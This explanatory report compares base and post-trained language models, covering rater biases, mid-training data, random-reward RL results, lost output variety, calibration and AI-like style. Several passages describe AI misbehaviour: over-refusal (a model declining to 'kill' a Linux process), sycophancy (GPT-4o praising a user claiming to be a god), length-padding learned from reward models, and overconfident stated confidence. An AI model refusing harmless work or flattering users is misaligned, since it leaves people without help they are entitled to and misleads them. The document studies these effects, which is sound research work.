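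The cost has continued to fall. The nanochat project records the shortest time taken to match GPT-2's CORE score, which depends on pre-training. By 5 February 2026, the record was 2.76 hours. Apidog's *train your own chatgpt* gives a later record of 1.65 hours, at a cost of less than $50, with a score of 0.263.

### Learning what raters like

A reward model predicts which answer a rater will choose, and people choose answers for many reasons besides quality. In the World War I example, the preferred answer is both more informative and longer, and one comparison can't show which of these mattered. If longer answers win often enough, the reward model scores length itself, and the language model learns to pad its answers. Lambert lists long, confident answers that are no more helpful as one of the typical results. The developers of Olmo 3 Instruct adjusted answer lengths in the DPO data to encourage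 shorter replies.

Instructions to raters can have the same effect. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 answered that pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT answered that the result could not be predicted accurately and listed the factors involved before mentioning that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told contractors to reward answers that express uncertainty.

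Over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests, has a similar origin. In 2023, a user asked an early chat model how to "kill" (stop) a running Linux process. The model replied that it couldn't help to harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert argues that such replies came more from the developers' guidelines for the training data, and sometimes from the system prompt, than from RLHF itself, though people often blamed "too much RLHF". InstructGPT is evidence for his view. It was also trained with RLHF, but its contractors were told to put helpfulness first during training, and the model followed most harmful requests.

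Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Raters may prefer answers that agree with them, so preference training is an obvious possible cause, but the early evidence was contradictory. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a short biography of a user with known opinions, followed by a question people disagree on. Their largest models, with 52 billion parameters, sided with the user in more than 90% of answers about philosophy and about research on language models. Larger models were more sycophantic, but the amount of RLHF made little difference, and even models trained without it showed the effect.

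The blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of this test on OpenAI's models in 2023 and got a different result. OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy at any size, while some of its instruction-trained models showed a lot. So training a large model to predict text doesn't inevitably make it sycophantic. The results may differ because of differences in the two companies' pre-training data. The test is written as a conversation with an assistant, and a base model continues it with the kind of assistant reply that its training text makes likely.

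Preference training can make the problem worse if the data favours supportive answers over accurate ones. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, extremely sycophantic. When one user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", it replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

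## Are today's base models still plain text completers?

Current base models still continue whatever text they are given, but some will also answer a bare request, which GPT-2 rarely did. The University of New Mexico had to drop Qwen2.5-7B, the first base model in its demonstration, because the outputs looked too much like an assistant's answers, even though Alibaba had not post-trained the model. "Base model" only means that post-training hasn't happened yet, and developers now put a lot of assistant-like text into the training that comes before it.

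### What goes into a base model

The Olmo 3 models are the best ones to examine because the Allen Institute for AI published their training data. *Olmo 3* points out that most reinforcement learning research starts from open models whose training data has not been published.

Web pages make up 76% of the 5.9 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pre-training data. The crawl runs to the end of 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, so it contains an unknown amount of text written by chatbots or about them. The team kept question-and-answer collections and chat conversations out of this stage. These collections are small, but they affect test scores so strongly that they would have hidden the effects of other sources.

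Chatbot text still influenced which web pages the model was trained on. For GPT-2, OpenAI had used Reddit votes to find good pages. The Olmo team instead trained a small program to score pages by quality. Its examples of good text included explanations written by Reddit users, conversations written by a chat model (UltraChat), and real conversations between people and ChatGPT (WildChat). The team discarded low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. As a result, a page that reads like a helpful answer was probably more likely to be included and repeated than an equally accurate page in another style.

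The larger change comes in mid-training. The table groups the sources in Olmo 3's mix of 100 billion tokens.

| Kind of text | Share of mid-training tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Mathematics written by language models | 19.2% |
| Questions with answers | 13.9% |
| Worked reasoning | 8.3% |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1% |
| Academic documents | 5.0% |

Language models wrote all the question-and-answer data. GPT-4o mini, for example, turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and an instruct model from Alibaba wrote questions about Wikipedia passages. Most of the instruction data comes from FLAN, which was used in 2021 to turn a base model into an instruction-following one, but Olmo 3 trains on it while still officially a base model. The rest comes from a collection the institute had built for SFT. The two sources together contain about 16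 million documents, compared with 2.2 million examples in the SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct. The long-document stage that follows takes two thirds of its tokens from the same mid-training mix.

Instructions are still only about 0.1% of the base model's training data, but they can have a large effect because few ordinary web pages begin with a bare request followed directly by an answer. Suppose that 100 documents in the pre-training data open with a request, and an answer follows in 20 of them (both numbers are invented). If mid-training adds 300 documents in which an answer always follows, the combined data has answers in 320 of 400 cases, so a perfect predictor would give an answer a probability of 80% instead of 20%. It would be just as good a text predictor as before, but it would be predicting a different body of text.

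The Olmo team also tried including the special markers of a chat template in mid-training. The resulting models wrote the markers into their output, and in one experiment the GSM8K score fell from 49.4% to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. With the template written in ordinary text, the score fell only to 46.0%. The final mix separates requests from responses with blank lines only, so Olmo 3's base models were trained on millions of answered requests but not on the markers.

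Mid-training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average on mathematics tests from 23.5 to 59.8. Most of that gain probably came from the mathematics data. When the team removed the instructions and worked reasoning from an earlier version of the mix without changing the total number of tokens, the mathematics average fell only from 48.7 to 43.1. Scores in every other group of tests also fell, but by less.

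*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar late training stage for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17.0 billion tokens of FLAN and 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics in that stage's data pool.

### Continuing text and answering questions

A recent base model can behave much like GPT-2 when given text that is clearly unfinished. Lambert prompted the 405-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 model, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly wrote "George W. Bush", then moved on to the governor of Florida, a deadline for gambling legislation, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009.

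Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found the same difference across many kinds of writing. They gave models the first 500 words of existing texts and compared the continuations with what the human writers wrote next. The base models, including the large Llama, continued the text. The chat models tended to treat the extract as a problem to solve, by summarizing it, rating it or answering questions in it, until the researchers instructed them to continue in the same style.

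Other base models already answer questions well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba trained heavily on mathematics, solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with Alibaba's standard system prompt and before any post-training. About 65% of its answers contained Python code as part of the reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. The model evidently treated each problem as a request for a solution and had a habitual way of responding. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that this model and the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B both did much better on the same problems without the chat template.

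Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, compared two small base models on 100 everyday requests and 100 harmful ones. A reward model gave their answers these average scores:

| Base model | Everyday requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.81 | −6.47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −17.96 | −21.17 |

These gaps are very large, since a one-point difference on this scale means a rater is 73% likely to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Qwen is the larger model, and a reward model can give very low scores to rambling or repetition, so the scores don't show how often either model behaved like an assistant. But they do show that two models with the same label can differ greatly before post-training. Hu and colleagues also used a second model to adjust Qwen3's next-token probabilities as it generated text. In several tests, adjusting about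 a fifth of the tokens was enough to match or beat Alibaba's instruct version.

### Models from before the chatbots

Researchers who want a base model without this history often use davinci-002, a late member of OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Milička and colleagues chose it as their most important base model because it was the last available GPT-3 model without reinforcement learning. They couldn't rule out that newer base models, such as Llama and Mistral, had been trained on the outputs of other language models. They compare davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", which scientists value because it was made before atomic tests spread radioactive material through the air.

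They call the model only "relatively" clean, which is sensible because OpenAI has not published its training data. There is stronger evidence that GPT-2 is clean, since WebText contains no links from after December 2017, almost five years before ChatGPT's release.

Older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 rarely answered a bare request. GPT-2 continued a homework assignment as an opinion column, and GPT-3, asked in French for a story about a frog, wrote more story requests. Their behavior suggests that ordinary web text teaches a model what answers look like without making an answer the usual continuation of a request. It is weak evidence about the effect of chatbot text in training data, because newer base models also had far more training and many more worked examples. A proper test would train two otherwise identical models, one with chatbot text and one without.

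### When random rewards raised scores

Differences between base models caused a serious problem for research on reinforcement learning in 2025. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems, replacing the usual reward for correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. The table shows how much each substitute raised accuracy on MATH-500.

| What earned a reward | Gain (percentage points) |
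|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer placed in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right. In GRPO, the training algorithm used here, the expected adjustment from them is zero for right and wrong attempts alike. Yet training on random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from real rewards. The same training did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models, or made them worse.

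Many papers had proposed new reward methods and tested them mainly on Qwen models. If almost any reward improves a Qwen model, a gain on Qwen is poor evidence that a particular method works. Shao and colleagues tested two of these methods on other model families and mostly found no benefit.

They traced part of the effect to the model's habit of reasoning in code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. This increase can't explain the whole gain, because even if every answer had used code with the same accuracy, the score would have risen from 49.4% to 60.9%, only about half of the observed gain.

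They think random rewards could strengthen a habit because of clipping, a detail of GRPO. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a set multiple of its old value, say 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.05 then has a ceiling of 0.06. For a token at 0.9, the ceiling is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so the limit never applies. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but clipping limits only how far unlikely tokens can rise, so over many updates the model does more of what it already tended to do.

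Wu and colleagues blamed leaked test problems instead. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved performance. They also attributed much of the apparent gain to the chat template, which had lowered the base model's starting score and so left room for training to recover it.

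*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects both explanations. It argues that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and that the result depends on how accurate the model already is. A more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded at random, so random rewards do it less damage and are more likely to improve it. The paper also notes that none of its training datasets are listed as sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This is a fair defense of the training problems, but it doesn't address Wu and colleagues' evidence, which concerns the test problems.

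*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers a better challenge to the leakage account. The study used newly generated word problems and two saved versions of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of ordinary pre-training and the other from just 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Both versions learned from the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each. The results were as follows when the answers came from the earlier version.

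| Version being trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |

Since everything else was the same, the difference must come from what the model had learned in those 5 billion tokens. The number of wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain it, because both versions learned from the same answers and rewards. The 80% is the best of 16 runs, though, and the small average gain means that most runs fell far short of it. The problems were also new but of a familiar kind, since the institute had created OLMo 2's mid-training mathematics largely to improve results on school word problems.

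In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. The score of a version from later in mid-training still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The instruction brought out a way of working that training could then strengthen, even with no problem to solve.

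These results complicate a test the Olmo 3 team ran on its own data. The team trained Olmo 3's base model with random rewards, saw no improvement on any benchmark, and took this as evidence that it had removed test problems from the training data. But if most runs with random rewards fail anyway, the lack of a gain is only modest evidence against leakage. A gain wouldn't have proved leakage either, if random rewards can help on problems that never leaked.

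*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, treats the cause as unresolved, since the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. But the main explanations all depend on something the model had before reinforcement learning began, whether a habit, a memory or skill at mathematics.

### What a comparison of base and chat models measures

Comparing a developer's base model with its chat model measures the effect of post-training, but it misses the part of the change from text completer to assistant that happened during the base model's own training. The amounts of data give some idea of how much the comparison can miss. According to *OLMoTrace* (2025), the training data of OLMo 2 32B Instruct included 1.6 billion tokens for post-training and 34 billion tokens that were new in mid-training, about 21 times as many.

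This matters most when a base model and its chat version share a habit, such as setting out solutions in numbered steps. The habit could have come from human writing on the web, or equally from answers that another chat model wrote and the developer added in mid-training.

The best reference model therefore depends on the question. For studying post-training alone, the developer's own base model is the right choice, where one is available (Alibaba released none for Qwen3 32B). Comparing the chat model with a version saved before mid-training, which the Allen Institute provides for Olmo 3, also captures the effect of the questions and instructions added in mid-training, but not the effect of chatbot text from the web. GPT-2 and davinci-002 largely avoid both kinds of text, but they differ from a current chat model in so many other ways that a researcher can't attribute the whole difference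 to assistant training.

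## How does assistant training change what a model writes?

Chat models give less varied answers than the base models they came from. Post-training can cut the number of different answers to a request by two thirds. Their probabilities are also a worse guide to whether they are right, and their prose is easier to recognize as machine-written. Chat models are worse at predicting how people behave in psychology experiments too, but the average effect is small even by the usual standards of psychology.

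### Random numbers

Asking for a random number is a simple test of variety because the right distribution is known. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked models for a random integer from 0 to 10. They compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four post-trained versions, all at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. One was Meta's instruct model, and the other three came from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe. The Tulu 3 versions had been through SFT, DPO or the full sequence, which ends with reinforcement learning. Each model gave 1,500 valid answers.

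A fair process would produce each number about 9% of the time. The post-trained models all produced 7 far too often, and Meta's produced it most of the time. The base models also produced 7 more than any other number, but by a much smaller margin. People asked for a random number tend to choose 7 too, so the models may have learned this bias from human writing before post-training strengthened it. Every 70-billion-parameter version, including the base model, was further from a fair distribution than its 8-billion-parameter counterpart.

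The researchers also asked for ten numbers at once. Ten fair draws from 11 numbers contain about three repeats on average, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, while every post-trained model's sequences most often had none. Avoiding repeats spreads the numbers out, so three of the four large post-trained models used the 11 numbers more evenly overall than the base model did. Their sequences were still less random, because a model that avoids repeats has only two numbers left to choose from by the tenth draw.

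Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found an even stronger habit in GPT-4o. It answered 7 in 97% of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 10, and 42 in 78% of requests for one from 1 to 100. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 about half the time. When they asked it to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%, it answered A all 200 times.

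Raising the temperature can't fix this. On some of these tasks, the leading token's score was at least 14 points above the next one's. The temperature T divides the scores, so a 14-point gap gives odds of exp(14/T) between the two tokens. Odds of 70 to 30 would need T = 14 / ln(7/3) ≈ 16.5, but OpenAI's service allows at most 2.

To find out when the problem arises, Jang and colleagues measured how much probability would have to move to turn a model's answers into the requested distribution. For the A-and-B task, always answering A gives a distance of 0.30. OLMo 2's average distance over five tasks was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Additional training alone doesn't explain the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 with further pre-training on trillions of tokens had a distance of 0.17, slightly lower than the 0.20 of the base model it started from,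 while the instruct version had a distance of 0.54. The base models were not reliable either. All three that the researchers compared with instruct versions failed both of the harder tasks with five options.

### Games and poems

Predictability is a disadvantage in games where an opponent can exploit it. West and Potts had each model play 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors against a program that could read the model's probabilities and always played the move that beats the model's most likely one. In hide and seek, a similar program searched the place where the model was most likely to hide. The table gives the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost.

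| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full sequence | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's instruct model | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The base model was the hardest to exploit in both games, and the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version was the second hardest. Like many people, the post-trained models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. An ordinary opponent can't see a model's probabilities, so the scores overstate how much a chat model would lose in practice. A program that needs a random number can get one from a standard software function.

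Poetry is a better test of variety that people might want. West and Potts had the base model, Meta's instruct model and the full Tulu model write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. People then made 720 comparisons between pairs of poems, judging originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model won on originality for all four topics, which would happen about once in 81 tries if the three models were equally original. It won on overall preference for one topic and on pleasantness for none.

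The base model's coffee poem describes caffeine dancing through the writer's receptors and ends "Kicked inside my synapses; wake up brain!" Tulu's begins "Rich aroma fills the air" and calls coffee a soothing friend. Across the poems, preference rankings correlated somewhat with pleasantness rankings (0.34) but not with originality rankings (−0.08). A reward model trained on such preferences would therefore probably not score a poem higher for being original. The contest was small, though, with five poems from each model on each topic.

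### Counting different answers

Most requests have no correct distribution of answers, so researchers ask the same thing many times and count how many distinct answers they get. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A program clustered answers that shared enough letter pairs. The base version of Qwen3-14B averaged 9.26 clusters per question, and the instruct version averaged 3.58. The instruct model's ten answers all fell into one cluster for 28.5% of questions, compared with 1% for the base model.

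These numbers depend heavily on the setup. Liu cut answers off after 40 tokens, and chat models often begin answers to the same question in the same way, so this limit exaggerates the loss of variety. On a smaller set of 50 questions, raising the limit to 200 tokens increased the instruct model's average from 3.02 clusters to 8.30. The longer limit may hide some of the loss, though, because longer answers share fewer letter pairs even when they mean the same thing. The loss also depends on the training recipe. The Tulu version of Llama 3.1 had 9.31 clusters after all its post-training, almost the same as the 9.46 of its base model.

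*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* measured how much answers differ in meaning rather than spelling. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, across 15 kinds of task. They used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then averaged the distances between the lists. The table shows how much each training stage changed this average distance, as a percentage of the base model's.

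| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct, the two models with full post-training, lost about the same amount of variety in total but at different stages. The researchers attribute this to the data. Two other models wrote the reasoning examples for Think's SFT, while Instruct's examples came from more varied sources. Instruct started from Think's SFT version, and its own SFT restored some of the variety that version had lost. RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO, kept nearly all of its variety. Making the Think models answer without first writing out their reasoning did not restore the variety.

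Counting different words can miss a loss of variety. Think's stories used a much wider vocabulary than the base model's, but they were more alike in meaning.

### Is the lost variety worth keeping?

Some of the variety that post-training removes is mistakes. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, the Olmo base model got 56% of single attempts right and Think got 93%, though both solved nearly every problem at least once in 16 attempts. The base model's many different wrong answers make its output look more diverse, so the researchers measured variety again among correct answers only. About 38% of the loss of variety remained on a test of short Python programs, and 83% remained on a test of following precise formatting instructions. On the formatting test, post-training therefore mostly narrowed the range of good answers.

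The trade-off is clearest in stories. The base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different ones, compared with 2.6 for the post-trained models. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the post-trained models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. RL-Zero kept its variety but won only about half of its comparisons with the base model. As a chat model, GPT-4.1 mini may favour writing like its own. But the people who compared poems for West and Potts also seldom preferred the base model's, so people would probably prefer the post-trained models' stories too, though perhaps less often.

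Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*. They sampled ten responses per request, using open-ended requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. The base model, Llama-3-8B, averaged 8.13 clusters of equivalent responses per request and a reward-model score of 1.28. Its instruct version averaged 2.58 clusters and a score of 7.62. The researchers describe the base model as 3.15 times as diverse and the instruct model as having 5.95 times the quality.

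The first ratio is meaningful, but the second isn't, because only the differences between reward scores matter. Adding 10 to every score would reduce the second ratio from 5.95 to about 1.6. The useful figure is the difference of 6.34 points, which in the Bradley–Terry model means that a rater would prefer the typical instruct response more than 99% of the time.

Wang and colleagues combine a base model and an instruct model in a program that switches between them as it writes. In one version, the base model supplies the next word when it is uncertain, since many continuations may then be possible, and the instruct model supplies most of the rest, including punctuation. The best combination improved on the strongest earlier methods by 21.3% when variety and quality were measured together.

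### Why variety falls

As in the earlier example about the First World War, reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty can turn a majority taste into a nearly universal one. This explains why less popular answers disappear, but not why a model would keep telling the same joke when many others are just as good. The formula for the best possible model, p* ∝ p₀ × exp(r/β), keeps the odds between two answers with the same reward as they were in the starting model.

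Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters break such ties by favouring familiar text. People tend to like what they have seen before and what is easy to read. The researchers use a base model's probability for an answer as a measure of how typical it is, and write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p₀(y|x),

where r_true is how good the answer really is and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for p* adds a factor of exp((α/β) log p₀), which equals p₀ raised to the power α/β. The result is

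p*(y|x) ∝ p₀(y|x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Among equally good answers, raising the probabilities to the power γ has the same effect as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. Suppose a base model tells three equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the first joke's probability rises to 0.66. If the penalty β is only a fifth of α, γ is 6 and the probability rises to 0.95. Even a modest bias among raters can have this effect if the penalty is weak.

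To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers with matching correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model measured typicality. This is good evidence that raters prefer typical text, but some of that preference may be reasonable, since equally correct answers can differ in clarity and clear writing may also be more typical. The estimates also use the average log probability per token, while the formula needs the log probability of the whole answer, so they don't show how large γ is in a real model.

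Raters also can't be the cause of variety lost during SFT. Olmo 3 Think lost most of its variety before preference training began. Jang and colleagues found that the instruct version of Mistral 7B, whose published recipe is mainly SFT with no RLHF, was much worse at making random choices than its base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce the distribution of its examples, so examples with little variety should lead to output with little variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this view, reporting that SFT has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. Models can be either less varied or more varied than the text they should match, and fine-tuning moved them closer to it in both cases. If this is right, a developer could keep more variety by collecting many different good answers to the same request.

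### Getting some of it back

*Verbalized Sampling* describes a remedy that requires no training. A chat model asked five times for a joke about coffee may give the same one each time: "Why did the coffee file a police report? Because it got mugged!" The remedy is to ask for five jokes at once, with the probability of each. The most likely response is then a list of different jokes instead of the same single joke. In creative writing, this method made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety. Human ratings rose by 25.7%, and more capable models benefited more.

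Jang and colleagues found a similar gap between describing a distribution and producing one. When they asked GPT-4o to write out the probabilities for their random-choice tasks, its average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it chose one answer at a time. The 0.03 result is less impressive because the prompt had already stated the target.

Their survey test is more convincing. Some researchers use language models in place of survey respondents, describing a different person in each prompt and adding up the answers. On 100 questions from American opinion surveys, GPT-4o's totals were a distance of 0.46 from the real results. Of the combinations of description and question tested 50 times each, 57% produced the same answer every time. Asking once for the expected distribution of answers reduced the distance to 0.22. For studies that need an answer from each simulated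 person, varying the order of the options and the wording of the question between prompts reduced the error by 21%.

### Less entropy, more information?

Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that earlier studies overlooked answer length. Chat models usually write more, and many measures of variety fall as texts get longer. They compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories, with 100 prompts per task and 100 answers to each prompt.

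They agree that instruct models are more certain about each token. For Gemma's stories, the average number of equally likely choices at each step fell from 8.7 in the base model to 2.2 in the instruct model. But the total entropy of a whole story rose by 29%, mostly because the instruct model's stories were longer and had more points at which to differ. The total rose by 2% for Qwen, which is within the margin of error, and fell by 64% for Llama.

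The relationship between answer length and entropy changed direction more consistently. In most base models, longer answers had less entropy per token, which suggests they became repetitive. In 11 of 12 comparisons, this pattern was weaker or reversed in the instruct model. After instruction training, differences in entropy between sets of answers were also about three times as strongly related to differences in meaning. A base model's uncertainty may often be about details that don't matter, or about unsuitable tokens from the tail of the distribution.

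The instruct models' answers were less varied in meaning than the base models' at the same entropy per token and the same length. Cheng and colleagues also note that entropy doesn't measure whether an answer is true or whether people like it. Still, their evidence is a good reason not to treat a fall in entropy as an equal loss of useful variety, since much of a base model's entropy isn't useful.

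### Confidence

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and that post-training made its calibration considerably worse. Work from 2026 finds that post-training also worsens calibration in smaller open models, but only when confidence means the probability a model gives to an answer. Post-training often improves the calibration of the confidence a model states in words.

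Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, tested base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests. They sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the percentage of its answers that were right. For example, a group with an average confidence of 95% and 75% right answers has a gap of 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group. The table gives this error in percentage points for MMLU, the broad exam.

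| Model | From probabilities: base | Instruct | From stated confidence: base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.4 | 21.3 | 40.8 | 29.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.2 | 22.3 | 36.6 | 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 23.7 |

Post-training increased the calibration error of the models' probabilities in all nine combinations of model and test, though sometimes only slightly. For Llama on a school science test, it rose from 8.0 to 8.5. The calibration error of the models' stated confidence fell in six of the nine, but an instruct model's stated confidence was never better calibrated than its probabilities.

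Post-training raised stated confidence in every case, whether or not accuracy improved. Llama got 82.2% of the school science questions right both before and after post-training, but its average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%. This was an improvement, since the base model's confidence had been far below its accuracy. On MMLU, the post-trained Llama was overconfident, with 91.8% stated confidence and 68.4% accuracy. But post-training doesn't always make models overconfident. On a common-sense test, Qwen's stated confidence after post-training was only 39%, although it got 82.5% of the questions right.

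The researchers also had each model explain its chosen answer five times. After post-training, the five explanations became more alike in all nine combinations, while the range of word pairs within them fell in six and rose in three. Chat models therefore tend to repeat the same explanation, though they don't necessarily use a smaller vocabulary.

The loss of variety also weakens a common check for errors, which is to ask a question several times and distrust the model if the answers disagree. Liu found that this check was no better than guessing on questions where all ten answers fell into one cluster, because the model repeated its answer whether it was right or wrong. The entropy of its individual tokens still helped slightly to identify wrong answers.

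### Style

Readers often recognize a chat model's writing by its polished phrases, hedging and very regular structure. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether post-training causes this style in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. They had base and post-trained models continue the openings of human-written news articles, scientific abstracts, stories, opinion pieces and college essays. They kept only continuations within 20% of the original's length. To make the comparison fair, they also removed base-model text that had broken down into nonsense or repetition.

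Pangram, the most accurate AI-text detector tested, classified 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations as AI-written, compared with 9.2% of the base models'. For GPTZero, another detector, the figures were 84.5% and 2.9%. Only one detector did not flag the post-trained text more often than the base models' text, and it also wrongly flagged a lot of human writing.

This is by far the largest difference in any of these studies, but it doesn't mean that base models write like people. Companies build detectors to catch the AI-generated text that people submit, most of which probably comes from chat models, so a detector may never have been trained to recognize a base model's writing.

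The second test avoids that problem. For each word in a continuation, the researchers found the longest run of words starting there that also appeared in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of text, human writing had the longest matches on average, followed by base models and then post-trained models, though the gap was smaller for opinion pieces. The human scores are probably too high, because some of the original articles may be in the collection, but this can't fully explain the difference between the two kinds of model. Post-trained models seem to combine words in ways that are less common in ordinary writing.

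### Likeness to people

A model that predicts human text well might also predict human behavior. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Psych-201, a collection of written transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses. A model reads the instructions and the transcript so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next response. Its score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the response the person actually gave, so lower is better.

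In one experiment, participants pressed a key to indicate whether a word exists. One participant wrongly rejected "seaplane". That mistake adds 2.3 to a model's total loss, before averaging, if the model gave it a probability of 10%, and 4.6 if the model gave it 1%. A model that is almost certain of the correct answer therefore does a poor job of predicting people who make mistakes.

Base models scored better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, but the differences were small. Measured as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values, the average difference was 0.11 for instruction training, 0.14 for reasoning training and 0.07 for training on images. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect. At 0.11, if both groups' values follow bell curves, a random value from the better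 group beats one from the other group about 53% of the time.

The gap has grown with each generation of Qwen models, from 0.02 for Qwen2 to 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. Over the same period, the base models got better at predicting people, so other improvements have outweighed any harm to this ability from the assistant-like text that developers now add before post-training.

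Binz and colleagues found that the most likely response of post-trained models matched people's choices less often than that of base models. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Lower variety can't fully explain this, because if post-training only made the models more certain, their most likely response would stay the same. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers removes some of the shortcuts and biases that base models learn from human writing.

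Adding details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality, education and clinical diagnosis, barely helped, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02. One possible reason is that the transcript already shows how the person has responded so far, which may be more informative than their age. The transcript may also explain why the overall effect of post-training is so much smaller here than in Jang and colleagues' survey test, where the model had only a description of the person.

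Further training can also make a model better at predicting people. Researchers made Centaur by further training a language model on an earlier, smaller collection of such experiments. This improved its predictions of people on tasks that were not part of its training, with an average effect of 0.28, more than twice the average loss from instruction training.

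## Does assistant training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Assistant training can both add abilities and bring out existing ones, and the balance depends on the ability. A base model needs very little training to start answering requests, so it probably already had most of what it needed. Performance in mathematics keeps improving with more training, and researchers disagree about how much of the improvement comes from new ability rather than existing ability becoming more reliable.

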